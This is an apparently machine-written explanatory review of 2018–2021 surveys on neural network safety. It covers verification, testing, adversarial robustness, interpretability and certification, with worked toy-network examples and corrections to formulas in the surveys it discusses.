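# Surveys of neural network safety that combine verification, testing, adversarial defence and interpretability

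## What are these surveys, and why did they put four methods together?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Engineers want to use neural networks in products that can kill people when they fail, such as cars and aircraft. In those industries, a manufacturer must first convince a public authority that the product is safe. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups of researchers wrote long reviews of methods that might help a manufacturer do this for a neural network, drawing on formal verification, software testing, the study of adversarial attacks and defences, and interpretability.

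The best known of these reviews is *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, by Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018). Others are narrower. For example, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, by Zhang and Li (2020), reviews only work on control software.

### The network and its inputs

Most of the research under review concerns feedforward classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a picture, in the form of a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. In a feedforward network the numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction only. Each unit (or neuron) in a layer multiplies the values from the layer before by stored weights, adds up the products together with a constant known as the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear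 unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, and then v = max(0, u)

The last layer has no ReLU and has one unit per label. The network's answer is the label whose unit has the largest total. Training means adjusting the weights and biases until the network's labels match, as far as possible, the labels people gave to a large set of examples.

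Huang and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden layers of three units each, two labels, and no biases. The three units of the first hidden layer compute 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁. For the input (0, 1), these sums are 1, −2 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The second hidden layer's weights turn those values into 3, −2 and 8, and the ReLU turns these into 3, 0 and 8. The output layer then computes one sum for each label, and the network chooses the label with the larger sum.

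In this run, some units were on (their total was positive) and the others were off. Researchers call the list of which units are on and off the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. When a unit switches, the formula changes. The third unit above, for instance, switches on exactly when x₂ exceeds x₁. Six hidden units allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns in principle, although some can never occur (the second unit never comes on, because −2x₂ is never positive). A thousand hidden units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, too many for any computer to check one by one.

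The surveys also need a way to say that two inputs are close. They use four measures of the difference between two lists of numbers:

- L0 counts how many of the numbers changed.
- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the size of the largest single change.

The choice matters. Suppose a greyscale picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. One person turns a single black pixel white, and another shifts the brightness of every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice.

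| Change to the picture | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

By L2 the two changes are equally large. By L0 the first is tiny and the second is as large as a change can be, and by L-infinity it is the other way round. So a claim that a network tolerates "small" changes means little until one knows the measure. (Huang and colleagues write that L0 violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This is a slip. L0 obeys that rule; it fails to be a true norm because doubling every change does not double the count.)

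A perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input, by a chosen measure. Much of this literature is about what can go wrong inside one. Huang and colleagues reproduce a case in which changing one pixel in a picture of a green traffic light makes a network label it red. In another, two misspelt words in a medical record change a network's output from positive to negative. Each is an adversarial example, which is a slightly changed input that the network labels differently although a person would not. Huang and colleagues point out that no adversary need be involved, since rain or a typing error can have the same effect.

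### The four methods

Verification means either proving a precise statement about a network's inputs and outputs, called a property, or finding a counterexample. Researchers most often check local robustness, the property that a network gives the same label to every input within a set distance of a given input.

Testing means running the network on many chosen inputs and checking its outputs against a rule for what counts as correct. It proves nothing about untried inputs, but it needs far less computation than verification, so testers can apply it to much larger networks.

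Adversarial attacks are procedures that search for adversarial examples, usually by finding the small change to the input that will push the network hardest towards a wrong label. Defences are ways of training the network, cleaning its inputs or detecting suspicious ones so that these attacks fail.

Interpretability methods are meant to explain, in terms a person can understand, why a network produced a certain output. Many score the parts of the input, for example by highlighting the region of a picture that contributed most to the label.

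### Certification, and why a trained network fits it badly

Certification means showing an authority, before deployment, that a product meets stated requirements. Huang and colleagues take the idea from the aircraft and car industries, and give the European aviation safety agency, EASA, and Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency as examples of such authorities. For software, aircraft makers follow DO-178C, a guidance document from 2011, and car makers use the MISRA coding rules.

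In aviation, roughly speaking, the manufacturer first writes down what the system must do. Engineers then break each requirement into more detailed ones until every piece of code implements a written requirement and every requirement has tests. An examiner can then check what any line of the program is for.

The testers also have to show how much of the program their tests exercised. The simplest measure is statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that ran at least once during testing. For the most critical airborne software, the guidance calls for a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a decision that is true when "a > 3 or b = 0" holds and c is not 4. The tests must make the decision come out both true and false, and must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself.

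None of this carries over well to a trained network, partly because there are no detailed requirements to trace. A car maker can require that the vehicle recognise pedestrians, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. If anyone could, there would be no need to train a network. Training examples take the place of the specification, and an individual weight can't be traced to a requirement, so an examiner who asks why a weight is −2 can learn only that training ended at that value.

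A network also has no branches worth inspecting. The code that runs it consists of a few loops that multiply and add, so a single input will usually execute nearly every statement, which makes full statement coverage easy to reach and almost meaningless. An ordinary program takes one path for each input, whereas Huang and colleagues observe that in a network a great many paths are active together and jointly determine the output. Several researchers have built coverage measures that treat each ReLU as a branch, since it switches between two cases, but a single unit seldom determines the output on its own, and no engineer gave it a meaning that a test could confirm.

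Huang and colleagues write that it is "still unclear" how to extend standards such as DO-178C to systems that contain neural networks, which they attribute to the networks' "lack of logical structures and system specification".

Aviation regulators still describe the problem in similar terms. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA said the main challenges included adapting assurance frameworks to machine learning, ruling out unintended behaviour, and coping with the limits of human understanding of these models. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully "through flow-down of requirements", the step-by-step breakdown described above. The agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025 and published a further draft of its guidance in June 2026.

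Huang and colleagues have no full specification to certify a network against, so they turn to robustness to small changes of the input, which they call "an important low-level requirement". A network is robust in this sense if its answer stays the same when a picture changes imperceptibly. Stating this requirement takes only a picture, a distance and the network itself, whereas requiring the network to recognise pedestrians would take a definition of a pedestrian. Robustness is therefore precise enough to prove or refute, which is the main reason why so much of the survey concerns it. It is also a much weaker requirement, since a network that gives every picture the same label meets it perfectly.

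### Who wrote the main survey, and why

The survey has eight authors. Seven worked at British universities: Xiaowei Huang, Emese Thamo and Xinping Yi at Liverpool, Daniel Kroening and Min Wu at Oxford, Wenjie Ruan at Lancaster, and Youcheng Sun at Queen's University Belfast. The eighth, James Sharp, worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, and the ministry paid for part of the work. The first version came out in December 2018. Early versions covered 178 papers, most from 2017 and 2018, and the May 2020 version covered 202. *Computer Science Review* published the survey that August, as Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2020).

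Most of the authors came from verification and software testing, not from machine learning. Kroening co-wrote a standard textbook on model checking, a technique for proving that hardware and software designs are correct. Huang and Wu had published a verification method for neural networks in 2017, and Sun, Huang and Kroening had adapted the software-testing criterion MC/DC to neural networks in 2018. In the survey's table of verification methods, all five papers in the group for methods that compute steadily tightening bounds have at least one of the survey's authors on them. This is no reason to distrust the survey, since these were active researchers describing their own field, but it probably presents safety from the side of verification.

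The survey's stated motive is public concern after two fatal crashes in March 2018, one involving a Tesla and the other an Uber test car. For the Tesla crash, it cites a news report by Electrek (2018), written when investigators had issued only preliminary findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued its final findings after the first version of the survey appeared, and they make the crashes look less closely connected to the survey's methods than its introduction suggests.

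The Uber car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the human operator to do so. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture led to several contributing failures.

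In the other crash, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, steered into the paved area between a California highway and an exit ramp and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 miles per hour. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributed the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver, who relied on it too much and was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

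Nobody tampered with an input in either case, and neither finding depends on a small perturbation. The Uber system's failure to recognise a pedestrian fits the survey's broad definition of erroneous behaviour, in which a network and a person would label the same input differently. But a proof of local robustness would not have helped, because it shows only that the label stays the same near a given input, even if that label is wrong. The remaining causes, such as the decision about braking and the poor supervision of the operators, lay outside the perception software.

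### The organising formula

Huang and colleagues organise their survey around the formula "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". They assume that a user can trust a system if an authority has certified it and someone can explain whatever it does. They model this on established industries, where certification happens before a product goes on sale and explanation may be needed at any time afterwards. A user manual explains what the product normally does, and investigators explain unexpected events in a formal report.

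Verification and testing serve certification, and interpretability serves explanation. On explanation, the survey also cites the EU's data protection regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Attacks and defences have no separate term in the formula, but they inform both certification and explanation.

The industrial analogy is more convincing for certification than for explanation. The NTSB's reports are explanations in the survey's sense, and they cover the driving system's detection record, the operator's phone and the company's management. An interpretability method typically identifies which parts of one input mattered for one output. That may be useful evidence for an investigator, but it is a small part of what such a report has to contain.

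Three of the four methods look for failures of local robustness, and this technical connection probably did more than the formula to make the survey coherent. When a verifier refutes local robustness, the counterexample it returns is normally an adversarial example. An attack searches for one directly but isn't guaranteed to find it. The survey's testing methods all relate to local robustness too, and several use attack algorithms to generate test inputs. Researchers working on one of these problems can often use tools from the others. Interpretability is less closely related to the other three. Some attacks rank the parts of an input by importance to decide which to change first. The survey also suggests that interpretability could one day help supply the specifications that verification lacks, but in 2018 this was mostly a hope.

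Despite this overlap, Huang and colleagues write that attack and defence techniques "cannot be directly applied to certify a DNN" (a deep neural network), because such techniques give no assurance about their results. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at that input, but if an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist that a better attack would find. Likewise, a defence that has only been shown to withstand known attacks may still fail against a better one. Huang and colleagues include these techniques for the insight they offer into certification, and separate out a small group of certified defences, which come with a proved bound on the effect of perturbations.

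## Which properties does the main survey treat as certifiable?

Huang and colleagues define four properties that a verifier can try to prove: local robustness, output reachability, the interval property and the Lipschitz property. Each concerns a network f and a region R of its inputs. R is usually a perturbation ball, although the definitions allow any set of inputs. (The survey also defines when an explanation is valid, but the definition depends on how highly people rank the explanation, which no verifier can compute.)

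### The example network

The survey's toy network is small enough to check all four properties by hand. Its weights are

W₁ = [[4, 0, −1], [1, −2, 1]]

W₂ = [[2, 3, −1], [−7, 6, 4], [1, −5, 9]]

Each inner list holds the weights on the connections that leave one unit. Huang and colleagues give no weights for the output layer, so the following one is an addition for illustration:

y₁ = v₃₃ and y₂ = v₃₁ + 12v₃₂

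Here v₃ⱼ is the value of the j-th unit in layer 3. The survey counts the inputs as layer 1, so layer 3 is the second hidden layer.

For the input (0, 1), the values in layer 3 are, as before, 3, 0 and 8. The outputs are y₁ = 8 and y₂ = 3, so the network assigns label 1. For the input (0.2, 0.8), the values in layer 3 are 3.8, 1.8 and 3.8. The outputs are y₁ = 3.8 and y₂ = 3.8 + 12 × 1.8 = 25.4, so the network assigns label 2. y₂ jumps because the middle unit, which has a large output weight of 12, is off at (0, 1) and on at (0.2, 0.8).

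By L-infinity, the two inputs are 0.2 apart. Now take the smaller ball of radius 0.1 around (0, 1). Since inputs must stay between 0 and 1, it contains the points with x₁ from 0 to 0.1 and x₂ from 0.9 to 1. No unit switches on or off inside this ball, so the whole network reduces there to two linear formulas:

y₁ = 8x₂ − 13x₁ and y₂ = 7x₁ + 3x₂

### The four properties

Written as a formula, local robustness on R means that there is a label k such that, for every input x in R and every label j,

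fₖ(x) ≥ fⱼ(x)

where fₖ(x) is the network's output for label k. Huang and colleagues adapted the definition from *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier paper by Huang and three co-authors. The example network is locally robust at radius 0.1, because y₁ exceeds y₂ by 5x₂ − 20x₁, which never falls below 2.5 in that ball. At radius 0.2 it isn't, and (0.2, 0.8) is a counterexample.

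In the lecture slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Huang defines the maximum safe radius as the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. This measures how far the robustness extends. For the input (0, 1), the radius is 29/253, or about 0.115, if any change of label counts as an error.

The survey adds a weaker, targeted version, which requires only that no input in R receives one particular label. This is useful when some mistakes are much worse than others. For example, a car maker might tolerate a network that sometimes classifies a red light as amber, but not one that classifies it as green.

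Output reachability concerns the set of all outputs that the inputs in R can produce:

Reach(f, R) = { f(x) : x in R }

For inputs in the ball of radius 0.1, the reachable set is a parallelogram with corners (8, 3), (6.7, 3.7), (5.9, 3.4) and (7.2, 2.7). The survey's verification problem is to decide whether the reachable set equals a given set Y. Equality requires that every input in R leads to an output in Y, and that some input in R produces each output in Y. A safety engineer will usually care only about the first condition. Huang and colleagues also mention an easier problem, finding the largest or smallest value of a single output. The smallest value of y₁ here is 5.9.

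The interval property drops the demand for an exact answer. It asks for a convex set that contains all the outputs:

Interval(f, R) ⊇ { f(x) : x in R }

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In the example, the box with y₁ from 5.9 to 8 and y₂ from 2.7 to 3.7 is convex. A looser box with y₁ from 3 to 9 and y₂ from 2 to 4 is also convex, but less informative. Convex sets are convenient to compute with, but they can include outputs that never occur. At radius 0.2, for instance, the inputs (0, 1) and (0.2, 1) produce the outputs (8, 3) and (5.4, 21.2). Any convex set that contains both must contain their midpoint, (6.7, 12.1), which no input in the ball produces.

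The Lipschitz property limits how fast the output can change. The survey defines

Lips(f, R, Lp) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ₚ over all pairs x, x′ in R

The Lipschitz property concerns the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs in a region (strictly the supremum, since no pair need attain it). The property holds if this ratio is at most a given limit. Huang and colleagues don't say how to measure the change when there are several outputs. If we take the larger of the changes in y₁ and y₂, and use L-infinity for the inputs, the example's value is 21 in the ball of radius 0.1. For instance, raising x₁ by 0.01 and lowering x₂ by 0.01 lowers y₁ by 0.21. Over the whole input square the value is 232, because y₂ becomes 211x₁ − 21x₂ when the middle unit is on and x₂ exceeds x₁.

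| Property | Question for the verifier | Answer for radius 0.1 around (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Do all inputs in R have the same label? | Yes, label 1 |
| Output reachability | Is the set of outputs exactly Y? | Yes, if Y is the parallelogram above |
| Interval | Does the convex set Y contain every output? | Yes, if Y is either of the boxes above |
| Lipschitz | Is the largest rate of change at most c? | Yes, if c is 21 or more |

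### How one property yields another

Huang and colleagues show that a Lipschitz value leads to an interval. If the output can change at most Lips times as fast as the input, then within distance d of an input x each output must lie between

f(x) − Lips × d and f(x) + Lips × d

In the example, 21 × 0.1 = 2.1, so y₁ lies between 5.9 and 10.1 and y₂ between 0.9 and 5.1. The lowest possible y₁ is above the highest possible y₂, so every input in the ball has label 1, which proves local robustness. An exact reachable set proves robustness in the same way and also makes it easy to check whether a proposed convex set contains all the outputs.

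Knowing that label 1 always scores highest doesn't tell us how large the margin is. A failed proof also doesn't show that the network isn't robust. With the looser box from earlier, y₁ could be as low as 3 and y₂ as high as 4, so the box can't prove robustness even though the network is robust.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a formula that goes directly from a Lipschitz constant L to a safe radius:

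radius = (largest output − second-largest output) / (L × 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For L-infinity, q is 1 and the divisor is 2L. With the example's constant for the whole input square, the radius around (0, 1) is 5 / (2 × 232), or about 0.011. This radius is valid but much smaller than the true safe radius, which is about 0.115. The smaller constant, 21, holds only inside the ball of radius 0.1, so it cannot be used to certify points outside that ball. Using it anyway would give a radius of 0.119, which is larger than the true safe radius, so the certificate would be false.

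These links explain why robustness dominates the survey's comparison of verification methods. Of the 23 methods compared, 22 can check local robustness and 21 the interval property, but only 13 can check reachability and 5 the Lipschitz property. Methods that compute an outer estimate of the outputs can't establish the exact reachable set, but the estimate is often enough to verify robustness.

A bound on a network's outputs can hold without guaranteeing the correct label. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, then ran a verifier on them. They distinguished "standard robustness", under which the outputs move by no more than a set amount, from "classification robustness", under which every input in the ball receives the correct label. Networks trained to have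 a small Lipschitz constant met the standard definition for 100% of the clothing pictures and 97% of the traffic signs, but met the classification definition for only 34% and 4.5%. Part of this gap may be ordinary misclassification, since classification robustness requires the correct label. The rest arises because a small movement of the outputs can still change the predicted label when two labels have nearly equal scores. A robustness certificate therefore needs to state which definition the verifier checked.

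Current tools still mostly check whether all inputs in a given region produce outputs in a specified region, which covers local robustness and the interval property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe each problem in this annual contest as a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. Their example is the local robustness of a digit classifier at one picture. The Lipschitz property instead compares two runs of the same network, which the contest's standard language could not express until its designers released a second version in 2026.

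### Two errors in the survey's formulas

The May 2020 preprint of the survey contains two mistakes in its definitions. In both cases, the formula accepts networks it should reject.

The survey's definition of local robustness (Equation 9) puts the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order. It requires that for every input x in R there is a label k whose output is at least as large as all the others. Every network meets this condition, since some output is always the largest. At radius 0.2 the example network meets it with k = 1 for the input (0, 1) and k = 2 for (0.2, 0.8), even though the label has changed. The correct definition requires a single k whose output is at least as large as all the others for every x in R.

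Huang and colleagues clearly meant the correct version. Their explanation just below the formula has the right order, and so do the later formulas that derive robustness from an interval or a reachable set. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), a paper on verifying robustness, avoids the problem by defining the property as a region and one fixed label. It also requires that label's output to be strictly larger than the others, whereas the survey allows ties.

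The survey's other mistake is in its definition of a test oracle, the rule that decides whether the network's answer to a test is correct. Under Definition 9, a test passes if each of its inputs lies within distance d of some correctly labelled input. This rule doesn't use the network's answer, so it checks whether the inputs are reasonable to test but not whether the network handled them correctly. Suppose that (0, 1) is a correctly labelled input and d is 0.2. Then (0.2, 0.8) passes even though the network gives it a different label, and it would pass with any other network too.

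Earlier work by some of the same authors includes the missing half. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, define a test input as valid if it is close to a labelled input, and separately define the network as passing if it gives the test input the same label as the nearest labelled input. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, combine closeness and an unchanged label in a single definition. This definition is slightly more lenient because the label can match that of any nearby labelled input. If a test input is close to both a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5, the network may give it either label. The later *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) also checks both closeness and the label.

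Neither mistake undermines the tools that the survey reviews, because their developers used their own definitions. But if someone copied Equation 9 into a specification, every network would meet that requirement, and a verifier would correctly confirm this each time.

### How a distance replaces the human judge

Even the corrected oracle compares the network's output on the test picture with its output on a nearby input, not with a person's judgement of what the picture shows. Sun, Huang and Kroening write that the ultimate requirement is for the network to agree with human perception on every possible input. Because there are far too many inputs and paying people to label them is expensive, they adopt closeness to a labelled input as a "pragmatic compromise".

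The survey also substitutes local robustness for agreement with a human judge. It defines errors and adversarial examples by comparing the network's label with a human judge's, but defines local robustness using only the network and the region. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this substitution in their traffic light example, where they approximate the human judge by treating any two inputs within a very small distance as the same.

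A proof of local robustness rules out errors in the original sense only if the network labels the central input correctly and a person would give every other input in the ball that same label. The verifier checks neither condition.

The toy network shows how this can go wrong. If people would give label 2 to every input with x₁ above 0.05, the proof of robustness at radius 0.1 would still be valid, because it doesn't depend on human labels. But it would guarantee a mistake at (0.08, 1), where the network must output label 1.

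The label at the centre is the easier of the two to deal with. The usual remedy is to count only test inputs that the network labels correctly and is proved robust on. Casadio and colleagues object to combining correctness and robustness in training, because a penalty meant to encourage robustness would also penalise a network that is robust but wrong. They prefer to compare the network with its own current output. That is reasonable for training, but an authority deciding whether to approve a product needs to know about both correctness and robustness, so the combined count is more useful to it.

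The assumption about the rest of the ball is harder to check. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested it on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used another group's network, which came with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test pictures, it would give the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for changes within that limit that would alter which digit a person saw.

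Their automated method searched the data for a similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. On 100 automatically altered pictures, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with them only 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but the ball contained pictures of other digits, which the network was bound to mislabel.

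A change of 0.4 is very large, and certificates for photographs normally cover much smaller ones. At a radius of 0.01 the assumption is probably safe for most pictures, but it can fail well below 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16/255 per pixel, or about 0.06, made a picture of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. A random change of the same size would have made no meaningful difference to a viewer.

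Shrinking the ball also leaves out more of the changes that people ignore. One of the survey's examples is a driving network that steers left instead of right when rain is added to the picture. A driver would easily see that both pictures show the same road, but rain changes many pixels, often by a lot, so the rainy picture lies well outside any small ball around the dry one.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their chapter on future challenges. They write that a smaller distance should mean greater similarity to a human eye, but researchers use the standard norms because human perception is hard to measure. They mention SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, as a possible improvement, but say that the computation it requires has limited its use. They also say that most of the techniques they review would work with other distances that are quick to compute.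 This may be true of the algorithms, but the meaning of a certificate depends entirely on the distance used.

No choice of distance is likely to remove the problem, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an "aligned" distance is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned if every input is always closer to inputs that people label the same way than to inputs that they label differently. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example, and would no longer need the network. Partial improvements are still possible, and researchers have tried several distances fitted to human perception. But *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the relationship between the standard norms and human perception as "not straightforward".

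The difficulty arises mainly with inputs such as pictures and text. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) say in *The CAISAR Platform* that verification research has stayed centred on local robustness because such inputs lack a written specification. When the inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, an engineer can describe a dangerous region directly and state which outputs are acceptable there. The survey's definitions allow this, since R need not be a ball. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property and cites the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu as a case where researchers verify such direct requirements.

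## Do the other surveys of the period certify the same things?

The other surveys cover largely the same kinds of certification. All the surveys compared here cover local robustness, and most also cover methods for bounding a network's outputs. They differ mainly in what they add. A few additions are precise statements that someone could prove, such as that a controller will keep a car in its lane. Others, such as a network's estimate of its own uncertainty, can support a case for safety but are not statements a verifier could prove or disprove.

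Two of these surveys appeared a few months before the main one. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) reviews solvers that prove statements about networks. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) focuses on whole machines, such as cars and drones, that contain a learned component. *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky, 2019) starts from software engineering. Zhang and Li review control software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) uses aircraft software as its model. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on transport but covers the widest range of topics.

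In the table, "yes" means that the survey reviews methods for the item, "briefly" means that it describes only a few, and a dash means that it reviews none, though it may mention the problem. The row for Zhang and Li is based on the five themes they use to sort the papers they review, so a dash there means only that the item has no theme of its own.

| Survey | Local robustness | Reachability | Closed-loop safety | Fairness | Privacy | Uncertainty | Out-of-distribution inputs | Training process | Explanation |
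|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leofante and colleagues | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — | — | Briefly | — |
| Xiang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | — | Briefly | — | Yes | Briefly |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — | — | Yes | Yes |
| Hains and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Briefly | — | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| Zhang and Li | Yes | — | Yes | — | — | — | — | — | Yes |
| Urban and Miné | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Briefly | — | — | — | Yes | — |
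| Tambon and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the surveys in the table reviews methods for privacy. Tambon and colleagues exclude privacy from their scope, although their selection criteria cover techniques that improve "data privacy". Huang and colleagues discuss out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, only in their chapter on future challenges.

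Two other surveys from 2019 differ widely in scope. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Arnon and colleagues, covers only methods that soundly verify statements about inputs and outputs. *Machine Learning Testing*, by Zhang, Harman and colleagues, includes fairness and privacy among the properties a tester might check.

### The common core

Leofante and colleagues write that all the work they know of concerns three kinds of property: invariance, invertibility and equivalence. Invariance is by far the most common. It has the form

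for every input x, if pre(x) holds, then post(f(x)) holds

where pre is a condition on the input and post is a condition on the output. Local robustness fits this form if pre is "x lies in the ball" and post is "label k has the largest output". Any bound on the outputs fits it too.

Conversely, invertibility requires that every output that satisfies post comes from some input that satisfies pre. Together, invariance and invertibility amount to the main survey's exact version of reachability.

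Leofante and colleagues' formula for invertibility contains a slip much like the one in the main survey's definition of local robustness. They write that for every output y there is an x such that, if post(y) holds and f(x) = y, then pre(x) holds. Any network with at least two different outputs meets this condition, because one can choose an x that doesn't produce y, which makes the "if" part false and the whole statement true. Their explanation below the formula correctly describes invertibility as finding an input for a given output.

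Equivalence means that two networks give the same output for every input that satisfies pre. The main survey has no similar property, which is a pity because engineers often shrink a network to fit the computer in a vehicle. A proof about the original network applies to the smaller one only if someone also proves that the two agree closely enough. Leofante and colleagues found only one paper on equivalence, and it dealt with networks with binary weights.

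Hains and colleagues use "stability" for the central property the surveys share, which is that a small change in the input should make a negligible difference to the output. They say more bluntly than Huang and colleagues that a proof of stability guarantees only that the network still behaves as it did after training, and that there is no specification to show that this behaviour was correct.

Hains and colleagues also mention a much more ambitious list of eight safety properties, and call most of them "premature" to consider until the engineering of deep learning matures. They attribute the list to a 2003 paper on verifying neural networks by B. J. Taylor and others, but it almost certainly comes from a 2016 research agenda on AI alignment by Jessica Taylor and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They cite that agenda later for the only item they take up, "inductive ambiguity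 identification", which means detecting inputs for which the training data don't determine the right answer.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

Xiang and colleagues devote much of their survey to closed loops, in which a network's output affects its next input. A network that steers a car, for example, changes the car's position and therefore its own next input, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture it receives. The properties from the main survey are a poor guide to safety in closed loops.

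A small example shows why. Suppose that a car's distance from the middle of its lane, x, would grow by 10% at each time step without steering, and that a controller adds a correction u:

next x = 1.1x + u

One network computes u = −0.05x and another computes u = −0.2x. The first has the smaller Lipschitz constant (0.05 against 0.2), so its answers are less sensitive to changes in the input, but it steers too weakly. With the first network, x still grows by 5% per step, and a car that starts 10 centimetres from the middle is about 1.15 metres away after 50 steps. With the second, x shrinks by 10% per step. Each answer from the first network can look right on its own, because the error builds up over many steps.

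Control engineers usually prove that a loop settles by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the stronger controller, x² works because each step multiplies it by 0.81. For the weaker controller, each step multiplies x² by 1.1025, and no other function would work either.

Xiang and colleagues summarise more than thirty papers on neural network controllers, many of which use this kind of proof. The proofs typically show that the error stays bounded and ends up in a small region around zero. These controllers have little in common with the deep classifiers in the main survey. Many use a small network to estimate unknown parts of the machine's dynamics, and this network keeps adjusting its weights while the machine runs. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the machine, and the supporting experiments are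 mostly simulations.

Verifiers can also follow a loop step by step. They compute all the outputs the network could produce, feed these into a model of the machine, and use the resulting set of states as the next set of inputs. Xiang and colleagues describe a method for doing this with ReLU networks when the machine's dynamics are piecewise linear. The problem is much harder for more general networks and machines. One group tried to verify a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, using a related technique that unrolls the loop for a limited number of steps. The group could hardly solve even the smallest instances.

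Xiang and colleagues call it "unrealistic to believe that one will ever verify all parts" of an autonomous machine. They see more promise in monitoring the machine while it runs. In the Simplex architecture, for example, a capable but unverified controller normally operates the machine, with a simple verified controller as backup. A monitor calculates which states the machine could soon reach and switches to the backup if any of them might be unsafe. In one version they describe, this calculation takes tens of milliseconds.

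Tambon and colleagues report a proposal to certify only the system that recovers from faults, not the network. They point out that this helps only if that system's monitor is easier to certify than the network. That is plausible for a controller whose inputs are speed and position, but much less so for a network that detects pedestrians in images, because a monitor that could catch a missed pedestrian would also have to recognise pedestrians.

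Xiang and colleagues also cover safety during learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and some errors are dangerous. In one method, a "shield" enforces a written rule by offering the learner only safe actions or by overriding unsafe choices. In another, a person blocks dangerous actions until a second program has learned to imitate those decisions. The formal guarantees depend on a good model of the surroundings. Xiang and colleagues cite a warning that the computed safe region may be wrong if the real disturbances differ from the assumed ones. In a later review of similar work, Tambon and colleagues found that researchers still usually certified learned controllers only on toy problems or simple control tasks.

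### Data, training and fairness

Urban and Miné describe machine learning as a pipeline in which people collect and prepare data, train a model and then deploy it. Nearly all the formal methods they found apply to the trained model. They argue that safety-critical uses require verifying the entire pipeline, and their account of aircraft software suggests what that would involve.

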